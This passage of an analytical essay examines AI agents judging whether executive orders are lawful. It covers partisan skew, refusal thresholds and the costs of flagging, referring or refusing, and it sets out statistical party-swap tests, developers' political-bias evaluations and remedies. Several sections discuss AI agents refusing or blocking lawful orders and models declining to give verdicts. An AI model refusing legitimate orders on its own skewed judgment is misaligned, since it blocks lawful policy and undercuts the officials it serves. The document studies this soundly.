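*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) is sceptical of quick comparisons with farming, where one disease can destroy a uniform crop, but takes the loss of information more seriously. When one official in ten objects to an order, the disagreement is a sign that the order may be contested, and that sign is missing when one model gives the same answer ten times.

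A second company's model is only a partial check because, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), different models agree with one another more than they agree with the right answer. The problem is worse among large models and among models from the same company. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Some questions are hard enough that many models get them wrong without sharing any particular bias. Likewise, if three models all reject an order, they may share a skew or the order may be unlawful.

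Uniformity makes mistakes quicker to correct, since one court ruling could change how every copy reads a statute. But O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a single district judge with unusual views could also redirect every law-following agent in the country. They suggest giving such disputes to a panel of randomly chosen district judges.

### Refusing before a court has ruled

A judge who blocks an order has usually heard from both sides, and the government can appeal the ruling. An AI agent's refusal takes effect immediately, and no one can appeal it unless someone has designed an appeal process.

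Courts need time to reach even a provisional answer. In the anthrax litigation, the service members sued in March 2003 and won a preliminary injunction nine months later. In January 2004, after the Food and Drug Administration issued a new ruling on the vaccine, the judge limited the injunction to the people who had sued. He issued his final ruling in October 2004, 19 months after the case began. An agent that received the vaccination order on the first day would have had to decide without any of these rulings.

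A refusal might keep a court from ruling on an order, because nobody may have a reason to sue over an order that never takes effect. If an agent wrongly refused a lawful order, the government would then need another way to establish that the order was lawful.

Human subordinates also have personal reasons to be careful about refusing orders. A soldier who disobeys an order that turns out to be lawful can go to prison, which discourages weak objections. But according to an essay in Lawfare, civil servants have legal protection when they refuse to break the law, and political and moral commitments that may lead them to resist. An AI system has neither set of incentives by default, and according to the same essay, such systems will probably be built to obey unless the law requires otherwise. The developer, or whoever writes the system's instructions, therefore has to choose the threshold for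 refusing.

### Responses short of refusal

An agent that doubts an order has options besides obeying and refusing. Under a handbook for American naval forces, quoted by Just Security, personnel should ask questions through the proper channels and consult the command's legal adviser when appropriate. An AI agent could raise its doubts in much the same way.

| Response | Cost if the order is lawful | Protection if the order is unlawful |
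|---|---|---|
| Obey and flag the concern | A reviewer's time | A record for later, but no immediate protection |
| Ask the official for legal authority | A short delay | Someone has to put a name to a legal basis |
| Refer the order to a lawyer | A longer delay and the lawyer's time | The lawyer can stop the order |
| Refuse | The order goes undone unless someone else carries it out | The agent takes no part in it |

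An agent should be much surer that an order is unlawful before refusing it than before referring it to a lawyer, because a mistaken refusal can block a legitimate policy. If *p* is the probability that an order is unlawful, *H* the harm from carrying out an unlawful one and *r* the cost of asking a reliable lawyer, referral is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *r*. If *H* is twenty times *r*, the agent should refer any order with more than a 5 per cent chance of being unlawful.

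A lower threshold also makes the skew affect more orders. If the agent sends lawyers every order that scores above 1, they receive 212 of every 1,000 lawful orders from the disfavoured party and 159 from the favoured one. If each referral causes a two-day delay, the disfavoured party loses 106 more days per 1,000 lawful orders than the favoured party. These delays are easier to bear than blocked policies, but an administration could reasonably complain about them.

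If an agent asks for the legal authority behind an order and judges the answer itself, the same skew can affect its view of whether the cited statute is good enough. If the agent must accept any answer from an authorised official, a skewed judgment only adds a short exchange of messages. A determined official can then always get the order through, though there would at least be a record of who vouched for it.

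Referring an order to a lawyer limits the skew better because the model no longer makes the final decision. But the lawyer may have political views too, and a department's own lawyers work for the president whose order they are reviewing. Those lawyers are probably more reliable at clearing a lawful order than at stopping an unlawful one that the president wants.

Some decisions cannot wait for a lawyer. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an autonomous weapon that mistakenly refuses to engage a lawful target, endangering the allied troops who rely on it.

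### Unlawful orders that pass without objection

The same skew makes the system more likely to carry out the favoured party's unlawful orders. Suppose that unlawful but contested orders score 2 on average and manifestly unlawful ones score 5, with the same spread as before. The threshold is 2.5.

| Kind of order | Refused, favoured party | Refused, disfavoured party | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
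| Lawful | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.5 |
| Unlawful but contested | 31% | 38% | 7 |
| Manifestly unlawful | 99.4% | 99.7% | 0.3 |

At the high threshold, which nearly eliminates wrongful refusals, the system still carries out 69 per cent of the favoured party's contested orders that are in fact unlawful, and 62 per cent of the disfavoured party's. A defender of the manifest-only rule can reply that stopping such orders is the courts' job. That is a good answer for a tariff, which the government can refund, but a poor one for an order that does irreversible harm.

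Even the kind of order that looks manifestly unlawful in a manual may come with a justification. Just Security discusses press reports that, after an American strike on a suspected drug-smuggling boat on 2 September 2025, the commander ordered a second strike that killed two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The reported justification was that the survivors could call other traffickers to retrieve them and their cargo. The article's legal experts reject that reasoning and consider the order clearly unlawful. An AI system that favoured the administration might accept such a justification and give the order a low score, and no later court ruling could undo the deaths.

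Flags and referrals help because an agent can use a lower threshold for them than for refusals. An agent that raises a concern about every order scoring above 1 would catch 84 per cent of the favoured party's unlawful but contested orders and 88 per cent of the disfavoured party's. If it could only refuse orders, and did so above 2.5, it would catch 31 and 38 per cent. Raising concerns at the lower threshold therefore also narrows the gap between the parties from 7 percentage points to 4. The agent would not flag the orders it still misses, so a reviewer who read only its objections would never find them.

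## How to test for partisan asymmetry in legality judgments

The simplest test for an actor effect is the party swap. The tester asks a model about each order in two separate conversations, once under each party's label. After several hundred orders, the main result is

*D* = share judged unlawful under the Republican label − share judged unlawful under the Democratic label

If the model classifies 52 per cent of the orders as unlawful under the Republican label and 47 per cent under the Democratic one, *D* is 5 percentage points. A negative *D* means the model classifies more orders as unlawful under the Democratic label.

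Aldahoul and colleagues point out that political scientists avoid the term "political bias" because it implies a deviation from neutrality, which nobody has defined well. *D* mostly avoids this problem, because anyone who accepts that a president's party is legally irrelevant should agree that *D* ought to be zero, whatever they think of the orders. *D* can still be zero when two errors cancel out, such as harshness towards Republicans on immigration and towards Democrats on climate, so the tester should also report *D* by subject.

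Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a model's answers follow patterns that depend on the role and instructions it receives, rather than a single ideology. A test of how a department's AI agent would behave should therefore use that department's instructions, and these should not reveal the tester's own politics, because models adjust to the questioner. It would also help to ask in some runs whether the agent would carry out the order, since its judgment of the order's legality can differ from what it does.

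Some models decline to give a verdict. If the tester drops those answers and the model declines more often for one party, *D* may be too high or too low. The safest course is to count "lawful", "unlawful" and "no answer" separately under each label.

### Choosing the orders

A party swap can use real executive orders, but a capable model may recognise them. It will probably associate a 10 per cent tariff under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act with President Trump, even when the text names a Democrat. It may then base both answers on the Supreme Court's decision, so the test would understate the actor effect. The tester can change the dates, amounts and agencies, then ask the model in a separate conversation which president issued the order. The tester should put any orders the model still identifies into a separate group.

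Invented administrations avoid this problem. The tester can invent an order, a statute and a president, and specify nothing about the president except party. The tester can also control how strong the legal case is, which is impossible with real orders. But a tidy invented case resembles a law-school exam, and a model may apply rules more strictly to it than to a messy order from a real White House. A fictional Republican also lacks the associations the model has learned for actual Republican presidents. If another model drafts the cases, as GPT-5.4 did for Wu's simulated jurors, its own slant may affect which facts seem natural.

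Matched pairs of real orders keep the real presidents and their policies. However, orders that raise the same legal question are hard to find, and even good candidates, such as the loan-and-tariff pair, can differ greatly. The public-health policy of turning migrants back at the border is a closer match. The Trump administration began it in March 2020, and the Biden administration kept it, with changes, until May 2023. But the pandemic had changed by the time Biden took office, and so had the strength of the government's reasons for the policy.

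Comparing real people has the same weakness. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts (85 per cent), compared with 97 per cent of its answers overall. Something besides the party label may have affected its choices, but the candidates and districts differed in too many ways to identify it.

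Orders signed after a model's training data ends are the best protection against remembered outcomes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, gives June 2026 as the models' knowledge cutoff. A tester could use orders signed from July onwards, with web search turned off. But there are few of these orders, and for now they all come from one president. At ten suitable orders a month, collecting 470 would take almost four years, and the model would be obsolete by then.

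Testers can still swap the party on those new orders if they leave out the date. Otherwise, a model whose training data shows who was president in June 2026 would infer that a Democrat could not have signed an order that August.

A sensible test would use invented orders for most of the sample and a smaller set of recent real ones to check that the result holds for them too, since no single source of orders is good enough alone. If the two sets give different results, the real orders are probably the better guide to what an agent would do, but the tester could not be very confident with so few of them.

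#### Separating the party from the policy

To measure the policy effects that a party swap misses, the tester can vary both the party and the order's aim. The table gives invented results for orders that redirect the same construction money under the same statute.

| Share judged unlawful | Republican president | Democratic president |
|---|---|---|
| Border fence | 60% | 56% |
| Sea walls | 50% | 46% |

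The model is 4 points harsher on a Republican than on a Democrat for the same project, which is the actor effect. It is 10 points harsher on fences than on sea walls when the same party builds them, which is the policy effect if the facts and the legal arguments are equally strong. In practice Republicans would mostly order fences and Democrats sea walls, so people would see a 14-point gap, 60 per cent against 46. Swapping only the party would reveal 4 of those points.

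Neither comparison detects a doctrine effect. To detect one, the tester needs orders for which two respectable theories imply opposite verdicts, and has to record which theory the model's verdicts match.

### How many orders a test needs

Suppose the real gap is 5 points, about the size of the loyalty effect that Epstein and Posner found in Supreme Court justices. A test with 80 per cent power would detect that gap four times out of five. The usual standard also allows at most a 5 per cent chance of detecting a gap when none exists.

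In an unpaired test, one group of orders carries the Republican label and a different group carries the Democratic one. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares judged unlawful, the number of orders needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *D*²

With both shares near 50 per cent, detecting a gap of 5 points requires about 1,570 orders per group, or 3,140 in all. Most of these are needed because the orders differ, and one group may by chance contain more of the weak ones.

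A party swap removes this source of error by comparing each order with itself. Only the pairs in which the verdict changes carry information about the gap. If *q* is the share of pairs that change, the number of pairs needed is about

*n* = [1.96 × √*q* + 0.84 × √(*q* − *D*²)]² / *D*²

If the model's verdict changes with the party label in 15 per cent of pairs, the test needs about 470 pairs to detect a 5-point gap. A gap of that size would mean that the model judges 10 per cent of the orders unlawful only under the Republican label and 5 per cent only under the Democratic one.

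| Gap to detect | Unpaired orders, per group | Pairs, if 15% change verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 115 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 470 |
| 2 points | 9,810 | 2,940 |

The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the share that change. To detect a 5-point gap, the test needs about 940 pairs if 30 per cent change, but only about 155 if 5 per cent change, all in the same direction. The tester won't know this share beforehand, so a pilot with perhaps 100 orders is worth running first.

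Suppose a tester runs 480 pairs, and the model judges 48 orders unlawful only under the Republican label and 24 only under the Democratic one. *D* is 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.6 to 8.4. That is good evidence of some actor effect, but the effect could be trivial or fairly large.

#### Random changes and repeated orders

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so some verdicts change even when the label stays the same. Aldahoul and colleagues set this randomness to its minimum, and the typical model then repeated its answers almost perfectly. A working agent may run with more randomness, so the tester should show the model some orders twice under the same label and measure how often the verdict changes.

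The Algorithms+Elections Project used this kind of check when it audited personalised election answers. Answers with and without ChatGPT's memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other. Without that baseline, ordinary variation could have been mistaken for an effect of personalisation. In a party swap, random changes should go equally in both directions, so they make *D* less precise but don't bias it towards either party.

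Testing more orders adds much more information than rewording the same ones, because a model that treats one wording of an order unfairly will probably treat the others unfairly too. If 47 orders are each worded ten ways, and results for different wordings of the same order correlate at 0.5, the 470 resulting pairs contain about as much information as 85 independent ones. Rewordings are still useful for checking that a result doesn't depend on one phrase.

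The tester should also choose the main measure before looking at the results. Testing each of twenty subjects separately would produce one false alarm on average, even if the label had no effect.

The sample should consist mostly of contested orders, because a party label is unlikely to change many verdicts on clear ones. The result then applies only to contested orders. If they make up 2 per cent of an agent's work, a 5-percentage-point gap on them means about one extra adverse verdict per 1,000 orders overall.

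### A lower threshold or poorer discernment

A positive *D* means that the model finds against Republicans more often, which could happen in two ways. The model might need less evidence of illegality before it objects to a Republican order. Or it might be worse at telling lawful Republican orders from unlawful ones, perhaps because its training data contained more slogans than legal analysis about them. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these explanations.

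It requires an answer key that classifies each order as lawful or unlawful. The hit rate *H* is the share of unlawful orders that the model flags, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of lawful orders that it flags. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Discernment and threshold are then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

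*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means the model distinguishes better between lawful and unlawful orders. A lower *c* means it flags more readily.

| Orders, with invented results | Unlawful orders flagged | Lawful orders flagged | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic label | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.22 |
| Republican label, lower threshold | 89% | 19% | 2.1 | −0.18 |
| Republican label, poorer discernment | 67% | 19% | 1.3 | 0.22 |

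In both Republican rows the model wrongly flags 19 per cent of lawful orders, so an administration that saw only its own wrongful refusals could not tell whether the cause was a lower threshold or poorer discernment. Unlawful orders distinguish the two, because the model flags more of them than it does for Democrats if its threshold is lower, and fewer if its discernment is poorer.

*D* can even fail to detect the second problem. If half of the orders are unlawful, the model with poorer discernment flags 43 per cent of all orders under the Republican label and 45 per cent under the Democratic one. *D* is −2 points, which looks like slight leniency towards Republicans, although the model wrongly flags nearly twice as many lawful Republican orders as lawful Democratic ones.

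Signal detection can't show why a model's threshold differs between parties. A model that rates every Republican order as slightly more suspicious produces the same results as one that rates the orders correctly but applies a lower threshold for calling them illegal. With real orders, a lower *d′* for one party may also mean only that its orders raised harder questions. A party swap rules out that difference in difficulty because it tests the same orders under both party labels.

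With 235 lawful and 235 unlawful orders, the margin of error on each *d′* is again large, at nearly 0.3, so the test could detect the difference between 2.1 and 1.3 but not one between 2.1 and 2.0.

### Calibration and the outcome test

The tester can also ask the model for a probability instead of a verdict, to detect shifts too small to change a yes to a no. If the model is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the orders it rates 70 per cent likely to be unlawful will turn out to be unlawful. The tester checks calibration separately for each party's orders.

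Suppose a model gives each of 200 real orders from each party a 70 per cent chance of being unlawful. Courts strike down 140 of the Democratic orders but only 110 of the Republican ones. The model is accurate for the Democratic orders and overestimates illegality by 15 percentage points for the Republican ones. The margin of error on the difference between the parties is about 9 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

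It is also reasonable to want a model to make errors at the same rate for both parties. But when one party's orders are unlawful more often, an imperfect model can't have equal error rates and also be equally well calibrated for both parties. The tester has to decide in advance which matters more. Calibration is probably more useful for an agent that only advises a lawyer, since the lawyer needs to know what "70 per cent" means. If the agent can refuse orders, each administration will care more about how often it blocks their lawful ones. A party swap avoids the conflict because both party labels are applied to the same orders, so the base rates are equal.

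#### What happened to the flagged orders

The outcome test requires only the orders that the model flagged and a record of which ones courts later struck down. Economists use the same reasoning to detect discrimination in bank lending. If a bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard than white applicants, the Black borrowers it accepts should default less often than the white borrowers. Likewise, if courts uphold a larger share of the flagged Republican orders than of the flagged Democratic ones, the model may have flagged the Republican orders on weaker evidence.

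The reasoning is sound for marginal orders, the ones the model only just decided to flag. But the outcome test uses the average of all flagged orders, which can suggest bias against the wrong party. Suppose a model flags Republican orders when the chance of illegality is at least 50 per cent, and Democratic orders only when it is at least 70 per cent. This model is harsher on Republicans. Now suppose the following orders come up.

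| Flagged orders | Chance that a court strikes each one down | Expected number struck down |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Republican, marginal | 55% | 11 |
| 80 Republican, blatant | 95% | 76 |
| 100 Democratic, marginal | 75% | 75 |

Courts strike down 87 of the 100 flagged Republican orders and 75 of the 100 flagged Democratic ones. The model is harsher on Republicans, but the outcome test makes it look harsher on Democrats. The many blatantly illegal Republican orders raise the share of flagged Republican orders that courts strike down, which hides the 20 that the model flagged too readily.

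The remedy is to compare only the marginal orders, those the model barely flagged as unlawful. If courts strike down 55 per cent of one party's marginal orders and 75 per cent of the other's, the model has a lower threshold for flagging the first party's orders. This comparison requires the model's probabilities as well as its verdicts, and it leaves far fewer cases. The test also requires courts to rule on the orders, so it works better for a system that flags orders and lets them proceed than for one that blocks them.

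### Who writes the answer key

Every measure in the last two sections depends on someone deciding which orders are unlawful. Court rulings have the best claim to authority, and the tester doesn't have to produce them. But judges appointed by different presidents disagreed sharply about the second Trump administration, so their rulings may contain the same kind of skew that the tester is looking for in a model.

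Suppose 50 out of 100 contested orders from each party are unlawful, but the courts strike down 60 of the Republican orders and 40 of the Democratic ones. A model that judged all 200 correctly would flag 50 from each party. Measured against the courts' rulings, it would seem too lenient on Republicans and too harsh on Democrats, while a model that reproduced the courts' skewed rulings would get a perfect score.

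Courts also rule only on orders that someone challenges, and plaintiffs tend to pick the weak ones. A test that uses only litigated orders is therefore a poor measure of how often a model would wrongly flag routine ones. The tester should also use only final rulings on whether the order was lawful, leaving out provisional injunctions and dismissals on other grounds. That shrinks the sample and delays the test by months or years.

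An expert panel can judge orders that never reach a court, but its members need to come from both political sides. Law professors who mostly vote the same way might agree on every contested order only because they share a theory of interpretation. In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, the Stanford political economist Andy Hall argues for bipartisan experts who are independent of both the AI companies and the government, because people can't tell whether an AI system is accurate by checking whether it takes the side they like. Forum AI, which Hall advises, has an interest in this argument because it is building evaluations of this kind and trains AI judges on its experts' decisions. Forum AI works on news and contested politics and doesn't mention the legality of orders.

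A legal panel might consist of six lawyers, three of whom have worked for Democratic administrations and three for Republican ones. They would read each order without the president's name or party and say whether it was lawful. The tester could treat an answer as settled if at least five lawyers agreed, because that would include at least two from each side. Invented orders would help here too, since experienced government lawyers would recognise most real ones.

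Kahan and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to think such a panel could agree, because judges with very different outlooks mostly gave the same answers to its two invented problems. But the key would have no answer for the most interesting orders, those on which the panel split three to three. For those, the tester has only *D*, which can show that the label changed the verdict but not which verdict was right.

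So the party swap should come first and the keyed measures second. A large *D* shows a problem without an answer key. If *D* is near zero, a panel's answer key can show whether the model still misjudges one party's policies, but only as far as the panel's two sides agree.

### The developers' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI both run large tests of political bias, and Anthropic's resembles a party swap. Anthropic gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as one to defend Democratic healthcare policy and one to defend Republican healthcare policy (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). The test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and the tasks included essays, jokes and evaluations of evidence.

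Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether the model helped both sides with similar depth and evidence, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

| Model, November 2025 | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic used its own model to grade its own model, which invites suspicion, so it checked the results with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of even-handedness ratings, compared with 85 per cent agreement among human raters in a similar exercise. The disagreements between the two AI graders followed a pattern. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked,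 while Sonnet 4.5 failed such pairs. This affected Llama 4's score most. A larger sample would not have resolved the disagreement, because the graders applied different standards of fairness.

According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent for even-handedness on the same 1,350 pairs without any added instructions, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. Most of the improvement in even-handedness came from humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. Anthropic updates the evaluation from time to time, so scores from 2025 and 2026 are not strictly comparable.

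In October 2026 Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99 per cent for its three 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, also ran its own test with 36 pairs of mirrored prompts. Its graders passed two of the Claude models on 34 to 36 pairs, with confidence intervals ranging from 82 to 100 per cent. A test this small can't distinguish a model that is even-handed 99 per cent of the time from one that is even-handed 90 per cent of the time. The site also repeated one request for an email ten times in a Republican version and ten times in a Democratic version. GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once, which is decent evidence of unequal treatment on that request but very little evidence about any other.

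OpenAI's test works differently. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
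- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than earlier models such as o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107). Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and strongly liberal ones affected the answers more than strongly conservative ones. This may reflect a political lean, but the questions are not mirror images. One charged liberal question asks why the country funds "racist border militarization", while its conservative counterpart asks why the military doesn't make the borders safer. The liberal question makes an accusation while the conservative one makes a proposal, which could explain part of the difference in the answers. Swapping the party named in a question avoids this problem because the rest of the wording stays the same.

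OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most people ask about other things. In Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's use is similar, OpenAI's estimate would mean bias in fewer than about 0.2 per cent of political responses.

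Other measures give less favorable results. The top four models in Anthropic's 2025 comparison scored within three points of each other, but *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) reported on a study in which six chatbots, including Gemini, Grok and Claude, handled political questions very differently. Anthropic also warns that other measures of bias might give quite different results.

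#### Why a good score says little about legality

Neither company describes a measure of legality judgments in these tests. Anthropic's pairs show whether a model will argue equally well for both sides. A model could get full marks for even-handedness by writing equally strong memos in defense of a Republican president's order and a Democratic president's order, and still call only the first order unlawful when asked for its verdict.

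The qualities that companies reward in their models may also make a legality test harder to run. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to avoid taking sides on contested political questions. That is reasonable in a chat about abortion, but an agent given an order has to carry it out or refuse, so it can't just present both views. On a set of yes-or-no political questions, The Stochastic Parrot found that Haiku 5.5 declined to answer 7 of 24 times and Sonnet 5.5 declined 6 times. If a similar share of legality questions went unanswered, a tester would need to try more orders to reach the same precision.

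The companies already have most of what such a test requires. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, and someone could replace the political requests with pairs of identical orders, one attributed to each party. The model would judge each order lawful or unlawful, so the test would need neither an AI grader nor agreement on what counts as an even-handed answer. With 1,350 pairs, the number Anthropic already uses, the test would have 80 per cent power to detect a gap of about 3 percentage points between the parties if the verdict differed between the two labels in 15 per cent of pairs.

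## Correcting the skew, and who decides what is neutral

A developer or a government can try to correct a skewed model by changing its input, its training or who checks its verdicts. Most of these remedies work best against an actor effect. A doctrine effect is the hardest to correct, because someone first has to decide which legal theory is right. Nobody appears to have tested these remedies on legality judgments, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

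### Hiding the president's name and party

If a model can't tell who signed an order, the signer's party can't bias its judgment of the order. The easiest way to try to get the same effect is to instruct the model to ignore the party, but this probably doesn't work.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested such instructions for race and gender. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, 65 scenarios that required a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each model judged every scenario with the person's race and gender included (informed) and again with both removed (blind). The table shows how far the informed answers were from the blind ones in logits (the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no"). A shift of 1.34 logits would turn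 a 50 per cent chance of "yes" into 79 per cent.

| What the researchers told the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about race or gender | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted copy, placed after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. But the instructions partly reduced the average differences between racial groups and between men and women, so a test of averages only would have shown some success. Similarly, an instruction to ignore the president's party might shrink the gap in a party swap but also make the model approve more orders from both parties, for no legal reason.

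Asking a blind copy of the model, which had never received the information, did work. Christian and Mazor also let the models consult such a copy. When told to ignore race and gender, or to imagine not knowing them, the models consulted the copy in at most 35 per cent of cases, and Qwen sometimes passed the person's gender to it. Models also sometimes overrode the blind copy's answer. It would therefore be safer for separate software to remove the details and for the blind copy's verdict to be recorded before any informed copy sees the order.

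An executive order is harder to redact than a loan application. The date, the name of a cabinet secretary or a campaign slogan can reveal which president signed it. The policy can too, since most readers would guess that a Republican ordered a border fence. A tester can check the redaction by asking another copy of the model to guess the party, but can't remove the policy because the model has to judge it. Hiding the party also doesn't correct a bias for or against the policy itself, and it can remove relevant evidence when the legal question depends on the president's motive.

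### Supplying the statute and the precedents

A developer can give the model the text of the statute and the controlling court decisions, so that it relies less on commentary in its training data. This should reduce any policy effect and the part of any actor effect that comes from a president's reputation.

The support for this is indirect. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy in Posner and Saran's simulated appeal, which suggests that models use the law they are given. The earlier example of two presidents with different reputations shows how much supplying a precedent could help. When the legal materials were evenly balanced, the model gave one president's order a 60 per cent chance of being unlawful and the other's 30 per cent. A new precedent that favoured lawfulness by 5 to 1 would lower those figures to 23 and 8 per cent, narrowing the gap from 30 points to 15.

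But somebody has to choose the precedents. In the tariff dispute, a file containing the appeals court's ruling for President Nixon's import surcharge would have favored the tariffs, while a file of major questions cases would have favored the challengers. A department's own lawyers would have reason to choose the file that helped their case. A search rule fixed in advance, such as "every appellate decision that interprets this section", would limit their influence. Even a complete file would not remove the doctrine effect, because the model would still interpret the cases using whatever theory it tends to apply.

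### Hearing both sides

Courts deal with one-sided arguments by hearing the other side, and a developer could do the same by giving the model briefs for and against the order. The opposing brief would counteract a persuasive memo from the government's lawyers. It might also weaken a doctrine effect, since the model would have to answer the best case for the theory it would otherwise have passed over.

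*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a non-legal experiment in which two models judged which of two answers was better, then exchanged up to three rounds of rebuttals. When a weak model was paired with a much stronger one, the final decisions were 24 to 32 percentage points more accurate than the first-round decisions. Pairs from the same model family and pairs of strong models gained at most 5 points.

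Debate may explain little of the large gains. Qwen3-4B paired with GLM-5.1 reached 89.7 per cent accuracy, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0 per cent alone, so the weaker model may have just adopted the stronger one's answers. Yang and colleagues also warn that their software counted any first-round answer it couldn't read as a vote for the first option, and didn't record how often this happened. They don't treat the result as proof that debate works.

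Opposing briefs also have to be about equally good. If one model writes both, its political lean may make one better than the other. Suttle and Lillis found that the order of the briefs can also change which side wins, so a cautious developer would run each case in both orders, which doubles the number of runs.

### Training for consistent answers

A developer could also train the actor effect away. During post-training, the model would judge thousands of orders under both party labels, and the training algorithm would penalise any difference. If *p*ᴿ and *p*ᴰ are the probabilities of illegality that the model gives under the Republican and Democratic labels, the quantity to minimise could be

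*L* = *L*₀ + *λ* × (*p*ᴿ − *p*ᴰ)²

where *L*₀ measures the model's ordinary errors and *λ* sets how heavily inconsistency counts.

Training on the penalty alone would teach the model nothing about law, because a model that gave every order a 50 per cent chance of being unlawful would incur no penalty. The formula therefore has to keep *L*₀, which requires an answer key whose answers are open to dispute.

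A model might also learn to give no verdict when a party is mentioned. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem. Developers train models not to use traits such as race when judging people. Leading models often went further and declined to assess a person's report at all, and how often they declined depended on the person's description, not the evidence. An audit of only the cases a model assessed would miss this, so after consistency training, testers should count missing verdicts as carefully as adverse ones.

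Training on invented presidents may not carry over to real ones, whose names have far more associations. The two versions of each order differ only in the party label, so the training does not address the effects of policy or doctrine. A developer could add pairs that swap the policy, such as the fence and the sea walls, but lawyers would first have to confirm that each pair raised the same legal question.

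### Panels of models

A government could submit each order to models from several companies and follow the majority. If five judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time.

A language model that votes several times on the same question tends to repeat its mistakes. In the July 2026 study that included the debate experiment, Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between such errors on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). On one benchmark it was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Predictions of the majority's accuracy were typically wrong by 8 or 9 percentage points when they assumed independence, and by less than 1 when they used a formula that allowed for the correlation. By that formula, if each of five votes is right 70 per cent of the time and the correlation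 is 0.7, the majority is right only 71 per cent of the time.

Yang and colleagues found that panels of different models also did worse than independent voters would have. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss with a panel of nine models from seven families. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth about

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*]

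independent judges. Kohli measured *φ* at 0.39 on the main test, so nine models were worth 2.2. At that correlation, no number of additional models could raise the figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent judges would have been wrong together on fewer than one. On two other tests, the best single model beat the panel outright.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges. Even when they agreed unanimously, they provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. None of these studies tested legal questions. Kohli's models, for example, had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with that majority. Still, the finding is consistent enough across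 tasks that a government shouldn't count nine agreeing models as nine independent opinions.

A shared lean is a separate problem, and independence between models could make it worse. Suppose each of nine models has a 55 per cent chance of calling a contested order unlawful under a Republican president and a 50 per cent chance under a Democratic one. If they vote independently, the majority will call the order unlawful 62 per cent of the time under the Republican and 50 per cent of the time under the Democrat. The gap grows from 5 points to 12 because voting reduces random error but leaves the lean.

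A panel of models is more useful if its members lean in different directions and it doesn't decide by majority vote. If a left-leaning model and a right-leaning one both judge an order unlawful, politics is less likely to explain the result. If they disagree, the order probably needs human review. But whoever picks the models can pick ones that will agree.

### Lawyers from both parties

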